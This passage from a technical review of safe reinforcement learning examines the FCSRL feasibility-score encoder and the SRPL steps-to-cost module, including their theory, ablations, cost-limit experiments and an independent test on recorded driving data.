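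where $\hat z_{t+k}$ is the vector predicted $k$ steps ahead. Each term is −1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### The feasibility score

The part of FCSRL that concerns safety is a prediction head, a small network that estimates a feasibility score from $z_t$. The score is the largest discounted cost the agent can expect from now on:

$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

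If every cost is 0 or 1, the maximum comes from the first unsafe step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the score is 1 if the current step is unsafe, 0.90 if the next unsafe step is ten steps away, 0.37 if it is 100 steps away, and 0 if there is none. A high feasibility score therefore means danger, despite the name. If the future is uncertain, the score averages over these cases. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the score approaches the probability of an unsafe step ahead.

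Cen and colleagues adapted the score from reachability analysis in control theory. Reachability methods normally need a graded measure of danger, such as the distance to the nearest hazard, but FCSRL needs only a cost of 0 or 1. The score reflects how the agent behaves rather than how safely it could behave, so an easily avoidable hazard still produces a high score if the agent usually drives into it.

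To train the head, FCSRL computes a target for each state from the current cost and the estimate for the next state:

$$F(s_t) \leftarrow \max\bigl\{c_t,\; \gamma F(s_{t+1})\bigr\}.$$

If the current step is unsafe, the target is 1, because no later cost can be larger. If the step is safe and the next state's score is 0.6, the target is $0.99 \times 0.6 = 0.594$.

This shortcut is exact only because costs are 0 or 1. The definition takes the maximum of the current and later costs in each possible future and then averages, while the shortcut averages the later costs before taking the maximum. Suppose a step costs 0.5 and the largest later cost is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Ignoring discounting, the true score is the average of 0.5 and 1, or 0.75, but the shortcut gives $\max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5$. With costs of 0 and 1, the two methods agree because a current cost of 1 is at least as large as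 any later cost, and a current cost of 0 is no larger than any later cost. In tasks with graded costs, the shortcut could make states look safer than they are.

A state's score also depends on the agent's next action. If one action leads into a hazard and another avoids it, an average of 0.5 describes neither outcome. The head therefore predicts a probability for each of 63 ranges of the score. The module's total loss is the dynamics loss plus twice the prediction error for the score. Echchahed and Castro warn that an additional prediction task may not help the main one and that its weight needs tuning. Cen and colleagues used a weight of 2 on every task and reported no tests of other values.

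Each training round updates the module (encoder, transition model and head) first, then the base algorithm's critics and policy. In tasks with ordinary sensor readings, the critics and policy receive the raw state and the vector from the target encoder, which changes more slowly than the main encoder. Neither the policy nor the constraint uses the predicted score. The PPO version, which discards old data, replaces the estimated target with the largest discounted cost in the rest of the recorded episode.

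### Is the score easier to learn than remaining cost?

Cen and colleagues chose the feasibility score because it changes less from step to step than the remaining cost, which a cost critic estimates. The table compares the two over six steps without discounting.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remaining cost | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
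| Feasibility score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Over the five transitions, the remaining cost changes by an average of 0.6 per step and the score by 0.2. Cen and colleagues state as a theorem that the score's average change is never larger than the remaining cost's on any trajectory.

When costs are 0 or 1, the remaining cost changes at least as much as the score at every step. Let $V'$ and $F'$ be the remaining cost and the score at the next step. At a safe step, the remaining cost changes by $(1-\gamma)V'$ and the score by $(1-\gamma)F'$. The first change is at least as large because $F'$ never exceeds $V'$. At an unsafe step, the changes are $1-(1-\gamma)V'$ and $1-F'$. The first is again at least as large because $V'$ cannot exceed $F'/(1-\gamma)$, the value it would have if every step from the next unsafe one onwards were unsafe.

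However, much of this advantage comes from scale. In the table, the remaining cost falls from 3 to 0 and the score from 1 to 0. Relative to their ranges, both change by the same total amount, but the score does so in a single jump. If only one unsafe step lies ahead, the remaining cost and the score are identical until that step has passed. The theorem is correct, but its published proof contradicts the score's definition by giving the score an advantage even in this case.

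A better argument for the score is that it varies less between possible futures. Suppose a robot in a given state will enter a hazard on its next step and stay there for either 2 or 40 steps. The undiscounted remaining cost is 2 or 40, but the score is 1 in both cases, so the head has a much steadier target. However, the score doesn't measure how long the violation lasts, and the threshold limits the total cost, which depends on that duration. The encoder can help the critic identify dangerous states, but the critic still has to estimate how much cost will follow.

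Cen and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the score is easier to learn. First, they plotted both training targets over part of the arena in the harder Goal task, rescaled to remove differences in units. The score's surface was much less noisy, and its peaks matched the positions of the four obstacles. Second, they tested how well a linear model could recover each quantity from two encoders, FCSRL's and one trained to predict remaining cost. The table gives the mean squared errors.

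| Encoder trained to predict | Error on remaining cost | Error on feasibility score |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility score (FCSRL) | 17.6 ± 5.2 | 0.139 ± 0.047 |
| Remaining cost | 17.3 ± 4.6 | 0.217 ± 0.096 |

In the first column, an encoder trained specifically to predict remaining cost predicted it no better than FCSRL's encoder, which suggests that remaining cost is a poor training signal. The second column is weaker evidence because the target scores came from FCSRL's own estimates, which favours FCSRL's encoder.

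### Rival representations and two cost limits

The main experiments used six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with ordinary sensor readings. A Point robot performed Goal, a harder version of Goal, Button and Push, and a Car robot performed Goal and Button. Every run lasted 2 million steps, a fifth as long as OmniSafe's benchmark runs, and each method had five seeds. Both base algorithms adjusted the multiplier with PID control. Cen and colleagues compared FCSRL with the raw state alone and with six other representations, using networks of the same design.

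| Representation | What the encoder learns |
|---|---|
| Forward raw | To predict the next raw state |
| Forward latent | To predict the next encoded state |
| Inverse | To identify the action that led from one state to the next |
| Temporal contrastive | To tell the true next state from randomly chosen ones |
| SALE | To predict the next encoded state, with the raw state kept as an input |
| Value-consistent | The same as FCSRL, but with remaining cost in place of the feasibility score |

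The value-consistent model is the best baseline for isolating the effect of predicting feasibility, since it differs from FCSRL only in what the head predicts. Any difference between FCSRL and the raw-state baseline also includes the effects of the extra networks and the dynamics loss.

The cost limit was 10 for TD3-Lagrangian and 25 for PPO-Lagrangian. The higher limit for PPO is understandable, because with PPO and a small limit, almost every representation failed to earn a positive reward while complying. But since the learner and the limit change together, the experiments cannot show whether FCSRL helps PPO or TD3 more. They do suggest that TD3 is the better learner for runs of this length, because the TD3 versions performed better overall despite the stricter limit, which cannot raise the best reward available.

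### What the module added

FCSRL earned more reward than the other representations on most tasks with either base algorithm. Most methods finished with a cost near their limit, as expected when a multiplier controls it, so the benefit was mainly extra reward at a similar cost. The exception was TD3-Lagrangian with the raw state, which exceeded the limit. Adding FCSRL brought its cost within the limit, so the difference in reward between the two versions is not a fair measure of the module's value.

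FCSRL beat the value-consistent model by a small margin on the easier Goal tasks and by a larger one on the two Button tasks and the harder Goal task, where staying under the cost limit requires giving up the most reward. This fits the claim that the feasibility score helps specifically with the constraint.

Some of the paper's other comparisons are less informative about the module. On Push, FCSRL with TD3 earned 11.8 and unconstrained PPO earned 3.1. As with PPO's low scores in CRAX, this gap mainly shows how poorly PPO learned the task, although Cen and colleagues count it in the module's favour. SALE with TD3 earned 8.6 on Push at the same limit, which suggests much of the gap comes from the learner.

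The same problem affects a comparison with four standard safe algorithms at a cost limit of 10. On the harder Goal task, FCSRL with TD3 earned a reward of 13.5 at a cost of 9.7, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 3.0 at a cost of 22.6 and CVPO earned 0.2 at a cost of 35.6. None of the four uses TD3, and the comparison leaves out plain TD3-Lagrangian, so it cannot separate the effect of FCSRL from that of TD3.

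Cen and colleagues also trained TD3-Lagrangian from images on three tasks. Two established image encoders did badly. CURL, which learns to match altered copies of the same image, earned almost no reward on the Car robot's Goal task. SPR, which learns from successive images, exceeded the cost limit on the other two tasks. The value-consistent model did well, and FCSRL did better. Training an image encoder on any cost-related signal therefore seems to help, and the feasibility score appears to be the better signal.

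### The ablation and the spread in cost

Cen and colleagues ran an ablation for TD3-Lagrangian on two Point robot tasks with a cost limit of 10, removing one component at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Version | Harder Goal: reward | Button: reward | Harder Goal: cost | Button: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FCSRL | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 10.7 ± 2.3 | 10.0 ± 7.8 | 9.8 ± 6.0 |
| No dynamics loss | 10.3 ± 2.9 | 10.5 ± 2.6 | 9.4 ± 8.5 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
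| No feasibility loss | 7.1 ± 2.7 | 9.0 ± 2.9 | 9.8 ± 9.4 | 10.2 ± 5.8 |
| No raw state as input | 5.9 ± 3.3 | 7.3 ± 4.3 | 9.7 ± 0.8 | 9.6 ± 6.3 |

Removing the feasibility loss cut the reward by 44% on the harder Goal task and by 16% on Button. If the ± values are standard deviations over five seeds, as in the paper's figures, the Goal drop is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance and strongly supports the feasibility score. The Button drop is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be chance and is only weak support.

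Removing the raw state reduced reward more than removing the feasibility loss did. Cen and colleagues suggest that the encoder discards information the agent needs to earn reward, such as the distance to the goal. When the observation consists of sensor readings, the module works better as an addition to it than as a replacement.

On the harder Goal task, the full version's cost was 10.0 ± 7.8, so the average is exactly on the limit and the spread is wide. If the spread is between seeds and roughly symmetric, about half of the trained agents exceed the limit, and some average 18 or more. Someone who trained a single agent with FCSRL could not rely on it to comply. The module also did not clearly narrow the spread. Without the feasibility loss, the spread was wider on this task (9.4 versus 7.8) but slightly narrower on Button (5.8 versus 6.0).

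### Tighter limits and longer predictions

An experiment with cost limits of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 provides the best evidence that the module's benefit comes from safety information. Cen and colleagues used TD3-Lagrangian to compare FCSRL with four other methods on the Point robot's Push task and the Car robot's Goal task. FCSRL, SALE and the value-consistent model earned very similar rewards at limits above 30, but FCSRL's advantage grew as the limit tightened.

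With limits of 20 or more, costs often settled below the limit because even an agent that ignored cost would have complied. The loosest settings therefore show how well each representation helps TD3 learn the task. FCSRL's encoder lost its lead in those settings, but it should have kept it if it were simply better in general. The experiment covers only two tasks, but this result is hard to explain unless the encoder has some benefit specific to the constraint.

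Predicting further ahead also raised FCSRL's reward, though the gains shrank. On Push with a cost limit of 10, its reward was 9.7 when the transition model predicted two steps ahead, 11.6 with four, 12.4 with six and 12.6 with eight. SALE's reward ranged from 7.7 to 9.1 over the same lengths. At four steps FCSRL's reward was 3.0 higher than SALE's but had a standard deviation of 4.3, so the fact that FCSRL scored higher at all four lengths is better evidence of an advantage than any one comparison.

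### What later studies made of the approach

Later research has explored related ideas more than it has repeated these experiments. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) describes FCSRL in one sentence but does not test it. Its encoder places safe and unsafe states far apart, and the agent checks the safety of its actions only when the current state is close to unsafe states it has already visited. This encoder therefore helps decide when to override an action, while FCSRL's encoder only supplies an input.

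One later result seems to count against FCSRL. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) present a module that predicts the number of steps until the next cost. They also tried giving CPO the current policy's expected likelihood of reaching an unsafe state, which is nearly the same quantity as FCSRL's score when $\gamma$ is close to 1. This did not improve CPO, which they attribute to its cost critic already containing the same information.

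The two results are still compatible. FCSRL passes on a 64-number encoding that also captures how states change, rather than a single risk estimate. With TD3, the score's targets also come from stored transitions, so they reflect a mix of recent policies and not just the current one. But the result suggests that a risk estimate may add little if the base algorithm's critic is already good. Neither study tested the other's module.

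*Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation* (Yang, Xu and Zhang, 2025) addresses a different weakness of learning from recorded data. Reward-related and cost-related features can combine in endless ways, so a trained agent will encounter combinations that were not in the data. The paper's method separates the two kinds of feature, while FCSRL adds a safety-related encoding to a state that still mixes them.

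Cen and colleagues proposed using the feasibility score to guide the policy directly, to make each state safe and not just the average episode. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) takes a similar approach for agents trained on recorded data. Its method, FOCAL, uses information about each state's feasibility during training. The paper's evaluation still counts a policy as safe if the average episode cost is within the limit, so it does not test whether each state is safe.

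Zhou and colleagues give some theory for learning a representation under a cost threshold, but it covers only features that predict how states change. These features correspond to FCSRL's dynamics loss, not its feasibility score. Learning them requires exploratory actions, which can cause harm even if the final policy is safe. The bound on soft violation grows as $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds of learning if those actions are excluded, and as $K^{3/4}$ if they are included. FCSRL's main results also exclude harm from exploration, since they report the agents' scores only at the end of training.

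## Paired experiments: steps-to-cost predictions added to six base algorithms

Mani and colleagues' SRPL (Safety Representations for Policy Learning) module predicts how many steps remain until the next cost. They tested it on six base algorithms, compared with two for FCSRL, and measured the cost agents incurred during training and their final reward. Both improved in most comparisons, but on the navigation tasks reward improved much more than cost.

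### Do early penalties make agents overcautious?

The motivation for SRPL comes from *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022), which defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In the paper's most extreme test, a SAC agent controlling a four-legged robot collected 100 steps of data and then made 100,000 updates on them before ordinary training resumed. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

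A milder version, with nine updates per step, also performed poorly. But when Nikishin and colleagues gave the failed agent's stored data to a new agent, the new agent learned quickly, so the problem was the trained networks, not the data. They fixed this by resetting some or all of the network weights at intervals while keeping the stored data, which raised SAC's typical score on a set of control tasks from 501 to 656.

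Mani and colleagues argue that safety penalties make the bias worse. An agent that is penalized heavily early on stops exploring, so it never collects the experience that would correct its view. They illustrate this with Island Navigation, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, which brings a penalty and ends the episode. They trained DQN, a standard reward-only learner for tasks with a few discrete actions, with and without an extra input giving the exact distance to the nearest water.

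Without the extra input, the agent came to expect low reward everywhere. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps. With the input, it expected low reward only near the water, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. This is good evidence that exact information about danger can prevent overcaution, but the experiment had no cost threshold and used no learned prediction.

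Mani and colleagues also tried resetting the DQN agent. Resets caused many more failures without significantly improving performance, which they present as a reason not to use resets where failures matter. The result also casts doubt on their diagnosis that the agent overfits to early data, since resets should then have helped, as they did for Nikishin and colleagues. A more likely explanation is that the agent had stopped exploring, so a fresh network had little useful data to learn from. In addition, four of the six base algorithms are on-policy and train only on new data, so early penalties can affect them only through the network weights and the range of states they go on to visit.

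Gao and colleagues found that the cost critics in CPO and PID Lagrangian underestimate cost, which is also in tension with the claim that agents overestimate risk. The two studies measured different things, since Mani and colleagues examined a DQN agent's reward estimates and did not measure the error of any cost critic. For constrained algorithms, the evidence of underestimation is more direct than the evidence of overestimation. An agent whose critic underestimates cost can still be overcautious if its update rule gives too little weight to reward.

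### Labelling a trajectory

SRPL trains a network, the steps-to-cost model, on labels taken from the agent's own episodes. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025), which later applied SRPL to driving, describes the labelling procedure in full. The procedure works backwards from the end of the episode, labelling each step that has a cost 0 and every other step with the number of steps until the next cost, up to a maximum called the safety horizon. It then groups the labels into bins.

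The table does this for a ten-step episode with a collision at step 7, a horizon of 8 and bins two steps wide.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps to cost | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Bin | 6+ | 4–5 | 4–5 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 6+ | 6+ | 6+ |

The last three states get the maximum label because no cost follows them in the episode, although the robot might have hit something at step 11 if the episode had continued. This error is small in long episodes. With 1,000 steps and a horizon of 80, it can affect only the last 80 labels.

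The steps-to-cost model takes a state $s$ and gives a probability to each bin. If $b$ is the correct bin, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log S_b(s),$$

where $S_b(s)$ is the probability the model gave to that bin. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Suppose that agents have passed through the same position ten times, hitting a hazard four or five steps later on three occasions and staying safe on the other seven. The average loss is lowest when the model gives 0.3 to the "4–5" bin and 0.7 to the last one. The model therefore learns how often each outcome followed in past experience.

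SRPL appends these probabilities to the state before passing it to the base algorithm. If the observation is an image, SRPL appends them to the features an encoder extracts from the image.

The prediction is closely related to FCSRL's feasibility score, which also depends on the time to the next cost, but SRPL gives the base algorithm the predicted distribution rather than an encoding. A distribution can distinguish between states that have the same probability of a violation. If half of past runs from one state hit a hazard after four steps, and half of those from another hit one after 60, the chance of a violation is 0.5 in both, but only the first state calls for immediate action.

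### The horizon, the buffer and the update schedule

On the Safety Gym tasks, Mani and colleagues used a horizon of 80 steps and bins of four steps, which adds 20 numbers to the state. They used a horizon of 40 steps on the other tasks, which adds ten. In tests on simulated driving, longer horizons improved success rate and total cost up to about 50 steps. Beyond that, performance levelled off and then fell slightly, which they suggest may be due to the extra inputs. Narrower bins also did better than wider ones.

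SRPL takes its training data from the agent's recent history, because data from the current policy alone cover few states and the whole history includes policies that behaved very differently from the current one. For on-policy algorithms it adds a separate buffer of labelled states, and for off-policy algorithms it stores the labels in the existing buffer. When the buffer is full, SRPL discards the oldest entries first.

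The policy takes the model's output as an input, so frequent changes to the model can destabilise learning. On-policy algorithms keep the policy fixed while they collect a batch, so Mani and colleagues could update the model more often than the policy. Off-policy algorithms update the policy at almost every step, and frequent model updates made their training unstable. For these algorithms, Mani and colleagues set the interval between model updates to 20,000, compared with 100 for on-policy algorithms (both presumably in environment steps), so that the model stayed fixed through many policy updates.

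### Results with the on-policy algorithms

The main experiments tested CPO, TRPO with PID control (TRPO-PID), SautéRL and CRPO with and without SRPL on four tasks, using five seeds. Two of the tasks were PointGoal1 and PointButton1, the easier Goal and Button tasks for the Point robot in Safety Gym, both with a cost limit of 10. In the table, arrows run from the result without SRPL to the result with it, and cost rates are multiplied by 100.

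| Base algorithm | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: cost rate | PointButton1: return | PointButton1: cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 | 0.91 → 2.21 | 1.64 → 1.53 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.96 → 7.31 | 1.09 → 1.07 | 0.15 → 1.38 | 1.13 → 1.08 |
| SautéRL | 3.63 → 4.46 | 1.08 → 1.05 | −1.45 → −1.01 | 1.09 → 1.04 |
| CRPO | 7.49 → 10.49 | 1.58 → 1.51 | 1.47 → 3.12 | 1.58 → 1.53 |

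In the third task, AdroitHandPen, a simulated hand has to turn a pen to a target angle, and dropping the pen counts as a failure. In the fourth, SafeMetaDrive, a car drives through traffic with a cost limit of 1, and each collision adds to the cost. The failures and costs in the next table are totals over training.

| Base algorithm | Pen: return | Pen: failures | Driving: success rate | Driving: total cost |
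|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 | 9% → 47% | 2,715 → 1,997 |
| TRPO-PID | 4,809 → 5,963 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 8% → 12% | 2,471 → 2,001 |
| SautéRL | 3,831 → 4,094 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 8% → 15% | 10,170 → 8,682 |
| CRPO | 7,893 → 8,800 | 5,752 → 4,626 | 22% → 53% | 2,966 → 2,889 |

Both measures improved in all 16 pairs, which is better evidence than most of the individual differences. If the ± values in the paper are standard deviations over seeds, CPO's gain in return on PointGoal1 is about three times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance, while CRPO's gain is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

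SautéRL's return improved the least of the six algorithms. Its increases on PointGoal1 and the pen task are smaller than their standard errors, and its return on PointButton1 stayed negative. The small gains are more likely due to its reshaped reward than to its policy already receiving the remaining budget as an input, since the remaining budget doesn't indicate where the next hazard is. Once the budget is gone, the reshaped reward applies the same penalty to every action, and a better description of the state cannot change that penalty.

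Adding steps-to-cost predictions to SautéRL reduced failures on the pen task by 31%. Mani and colleagues suggest that SautéRL struggles on this task because its budget input does not change until a violation occurs, so the agent gets no advance warning. The steps-to-cost prediction changes as the agent gets closer to a violation.

The benefits were more mixed on three running robots (Ant, Hopper and Walker2d), where a fall counts as a failure. On Ant, adding SRPL to CRPO reduced falls but left the return about the same, while adding it to CPO raised the return and reduced falls only slightly.

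The comparisons are less controlled than those for FCSRL. Mani and colleagues tuned the module's batch size and update interval but mostly took the base algorithms' settings from existing libraries. They also did not test a module of similar size that predicts something unrelated to safety. Part of the gain could therefore come from tuning or from the extra network.

### Results with the off-policy algorithms

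Mani and colleagues tested Conservative Safety Critics (CSC) and CVPO on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 for 2 million steps. CSC, which filters out actions its critic considers dangerous, kept cost lower than CVPO but earned less reward. Adding SRPL made both algorithms learn faster, and their returns after 2 million steps were comparable to those of on-policy CPO with SRPL.

The evidence for these two algorithms is more limited because the paper reports their results only as learning curves. Mani and colleagues also could not get CVPO to train stably on the pen task or on Ant, so the CVPO results come only from navigation.

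### What the cost rates say about the threshold

A cost limit of 10 in a 1,000-step episode allows 0.01 per step, which is 1.00 in the units of the table. Ray and colleagues give the general test. If $\rho$ is the cost rate and $T$ the average episode length, the average training episode met the limit when

$$\rho\,T \le d .$$

CPO's cost rate on PointGoal1 corresponds to an average cost of 16.1 per episode, and adding SRPL lowered that average to 14.9. The lowest rate in the table, for SautéRL with SRPL on PointButton1, corresponds to 10.4 per episode. Every listed method therefore exceeded the cost limit on average over training, with or without SRPL.

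That does not show that the final policies exceeded it, because we can't tell from a cost rate whether violations came early or late. Ray and colleagues similarly acknowledge that large swings in cost can produce the same rate as a steady cost.

The rates also make it less clear that overcaution held CPO back, since its cost averaged 61% above the limit. CPO may have taken too many risks early on and become overcautious later, but the simpler explanation is that it was slow to learn both the task and the hazards.

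A further experiment compared CPO with and without SRPL on PointGoal1 using three kinds of sensor. LiDAR gives distances to nearby objects, a depth camera gives an image of distances, and an RGB camera gives an ordinary colour image. With LiDAR, adding SRPL lowered the cost rate from 1.61 to 1.49, or about 7%. The paper reports this as a 19.67% reduction because it counts only the excess above 1.00, which fell from 0.61 to 0.49. The table gives the reductions calculated both ways.

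| Sensor | Return | Cost rate | Cut in excess above 1.00 | Cut in whole rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 6.45 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 | 20% | 7% |
| Depth camera | 3.78 → 9.44 | 1.91 → 1.66 | 27% | 13% |
| RGB camera | 2.54 → 8.13 | 2.00 → 1.70 | 30% | 15% |

Both percentages are legitimate if labelled clearly. The excess measures progress towards compliance, while the whole rate measures how many unsafe steps the agent took. Ray and colleagues prefer to count all cost, because equal amounts of cost usually represent equal risk, whether above or below a threshold.

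Mani and colleagues conclude from this experiment that safety representations become increasingly important as observations become more complex. The percentage gain in return supports this, rising from roughly 80% with LiDAR to 220% with the RGB camera, but it grew mainly because CPO alone did worse with cameras. The absolute gain was almost the same with every sensor, between 5.2 and 5.7. The absolute reduction in cost did grow, from 0.12 to 0.30, though costs with the cameras also varied much more between runs.

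### Which features of the prediction matter

Mani and colleagues compared three safety representations for CPO. The first, a single number giving the current policy's likelihood of reaching an unsafe state, did not improve CPO. The second, a distribution over steps to cost trained only on data from the current policy, did improve it. The full SRPL version, which trains the same distribution on data from recent policies as well, improved it more.

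The results suggest that the timing of danger is useful information that CPO's cost critic does not already supply. They also support training on older data. According to Mani and colleagues, this helps because data from several policies cover more states and the predictions change less abruptly when the policy changes.

They describe the resulting representation as "state-centric", meaning that it captures the danger of a state rather than the habits of a particular policy. Driving in the wrong lane, for example, is dangerous for any driver. The labels are only partly state-centric, because they still depend on what past policies did next. A safe position beside a hazard will look dangerous if earlier agents often drove into the hazard from there. As the agent improves and old data leave the buffer, the predicted number of steps to the next cost should grow, even though the arena has not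 changed.

### Transfer to another task and another limit

If the model captures something about hazards in general, it should remain useful on a new task. Mani and colleagues trained it on PointButton1 and transferred it to PointGoal1. To use the same network on both tasks, they merged the separate sensor readings for each object type into one set giving the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

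CPO with a new policy and the transferred model kept fixed learned PointGoal1 faster than CPO alone and met the cost limit sooner. A model trained from scratch on PointGoal1 was better by the end. Mani and colleagues attribute this to the different hazards in the two tasks. Continuing to train the transferred model closed the gap and still brought cost within the limit sooner than training from scratch.

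They also transferred the policy along with the model. CPO learned faster with a transferred policy than from scratch, and faster still with the fixed model added. Training the model further gave the best results for both reward and cost. The fixed model also sped up learning when the cost limit on PointGoal1 differed from the limit of 10 used for PointButton1. This makes sense because the number of steps to a hazard does not depend on how many violations a designer allows.

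The tests support reuse between closely related tasks. Both tasks use the same robot in a flat arena with the same kind of circular hazard, and PointButton1 also has moving obstacles. The PointGoal1 results do not include the cost of training on PointButton1, so transfer reduces harm overall only if that earlier training is already finished, takes place in simulation or supplies a model for many later tasks.

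### The collapse of learning near a limit of zero

Mani and colleagues found that lowering CPO's cost limit on the pen task reduced both failures and performance. A drop costs 1 and can happen only once per episode, so a limit of 0.01 allows a drop in one episode out of 100. At that limit, the agent was so overly cautious that it learned nothing about the task and ended up not moving.

SRPL reduced the trade-off between reward and safety but did not remove it. Mani and colleagues varied CPO's cost limit and CSC's initial Lagrange multiplier on the pen task and Ant. For a similar number of failures, the versions with SRPL earned more reward, and SRPL's advantage grew as the safety requirement became stricter. FCSRL's advantage also grew as the limit tightened. But a limit of 0 still stopped agents from learning the pen and running tasks, so Mani and colleagues used 0.1 for agents with and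 without SRPL in the main experiments.

They blame the collapse on primacy bias. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) attributes it instead to CPO's recovery step, which ignores reward whenever no available update would meet the limit. Suppose a robot can enter a room where one action is harmful and another is safe and earns a reward. The best policy is to enter and take the safe action. But while the robot still sometimes takes the harmful one, entering the room adds to the expected cost. Wagner and colleagues prove that in a simple problem of this form with a limit of zero, CPO never makes the robot more likely to enter than it was at the start.

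SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available, 75% in the main experiments, and leaves the rest of the step free to improve reward. It was compared with ten existing algorithms at a cost limit of zero. On the harder Goal task with the Point robot, CPO completed 86% of episodes without any cost but had an average reward of −1.5, while SB-TRPO completed 68% without cost and averaged 2.4. On another task, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the direction that would raise reward or pointed away from it, which suggests that CPO spent much of its training in recovery.

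The recovery step is a more specific explanation than primacy bias, and changing the update rule did restore learning. But the recovery step cannot fully explain poor performance at a limit of zero, because PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which don't have one, also finished with negative rewards on the harder Push task. Wagner and colleagues point out that cost can never fall below a limit of zero, so the standard multiplier can only rise. Neither study tested SRPL with SB-TRPO. That test would show whether better predictions still help once the update rule accounts for reward.

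### Slow-building danger and degrees of harm

Mani and colleagues acknowledge that SRPL misses dangers that build up slowly. In their example, an agent enters a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The agent is certain to fail once it enters, but if the end is 200 steps away and the horizon is 80, the entrance gets the same label as a completely safe state. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from states from which the current policy will continue to satisfy them. SRPL can identify the second group only as far ahead as its horizon.

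Mani and colleagues think such cases are not typical of robots and other high-risk agents. That may be true of a small robot that can stop almost at once, but it is less likely to be true of a heavy vehicle that needs a long distance to brake. A longer horizon would help in principle, though they found no benefit beyond about 50 steps in their driving tests.

They also acknowledge that SRPL ignores how severe a harm is. Its labels record when the next cost occurs but not its size, so a scraped bumper and a serious crash get the same label if they are the same number of steps away. The labels also omit how long a violation lasts, as does FCSRL's feasibility score.

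## An independent test on recorded driving data

The evidence for SRPL described so far comes from its designers, Mani and colleagues. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested it independently by adding its steps-to-cost predictions to five base algorithms and training the agents on recorded traffic. Success rate and cost both improved in four of their ten comparisons. This result is much weaker than that of Mani and colleagues, who found gains on both of their measures in all 16 of their main comparisons.

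### Recorded traffic in a simulator

The scenarios came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and NuPlan, two large collections of real driving logs. *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and Feng, 2023) describes a platform that turns such logs into simulated scenes with the same roads and traffic. An agent can take the place of the recorded driver, but if the other cars only repeat their recorded movements, they cannot brake for an agent that drives differently.

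Keswani and Bhattacharyya used 5,000 scenarios for training and 1,000 for validation. They trained each version of each algorithm with four seeds for 3.84 million steps, using the same network sizes throughout. The steps-to-cost model covered the next 60 steps in bins of two, which added 30 numbers to the observation.

The two main measures were the success rate, the share of scenarios in which the car reached its destination, and the average cost, which adds up unsafe events such as collisions within a scenario. A car can therefore reach its destination and still cause harm. In one test on Waymo scenarios, plain OnCRPO (OmniSafe's on-policy version of CRPO) reached its destination 90% of the time, but its average cost of 7.61 was the highest of the ten agents compared.

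### Mixed results in ten pairs

Each pair compares a base algorithm with and without SRPL on the dataset it was trained on. The table groups the pairs by the effect of adding SRPL.

| Effect of adding SRPL | Waymo | NuPlan | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rose and cost fell | PPO-Lagrangian, OnCRPO, P3O | P3O | 4 |
| Success fell and cost fell | CPO | CPO, PPO-Lagrangian | 3 |
| Cost rose | TRPO-PID | TRPO-PID, OnCRPO | 3 |

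Average cost fell in seven pairs and rose in three. Success rose in six pairs, including two of the three where cost rose. On Waymo, TRPO-PID's reward rose 59% and its cost rose 6%, a trade-off many designers would accept. Cost rose much more on NuPlan, from 2.49 to 5.17 for TRPO-PID and from 1.56 to 3.52 for OnCRPO.

These counts are only slightly better than chance. If SRPL had no effect and each result were equally likely to go either way, cost would fall in at least seven of ten pairs about 17% of the time. Both measures would improve in two or three pairs on average, compared with the four observed.

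Three of the base algorithms, CPO, TRPO-PID and CRPO, also appeared in the driving experiment by Mani and colleagues. In the new study, these three algorithms account for six pairs, and both measures improved in only one, OnCRPO on Waymo.

### Why CPO lost success

The reversal is clearest for CPO. Mani and colleagues had raised its success rate from 9% to 47% by adding SRPL, but here SRPL lowered its success on both datasets, along with its cost. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that CPO's trust region and SRPL's predictions together make the agent too conservative in complex driving scenes, where more constraints interact.

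They did not test this explanation, for example by varying the size of the trust region, and two of their results count against it. TRPO-PID also uses a trust region, yet SRPL raised its reward and success on Waymo. When they tested the Waymo-trained CPO agents on NuPlan, the version with SRPL had a higher success rate and a lower cost, even though these were also real driving scenes.

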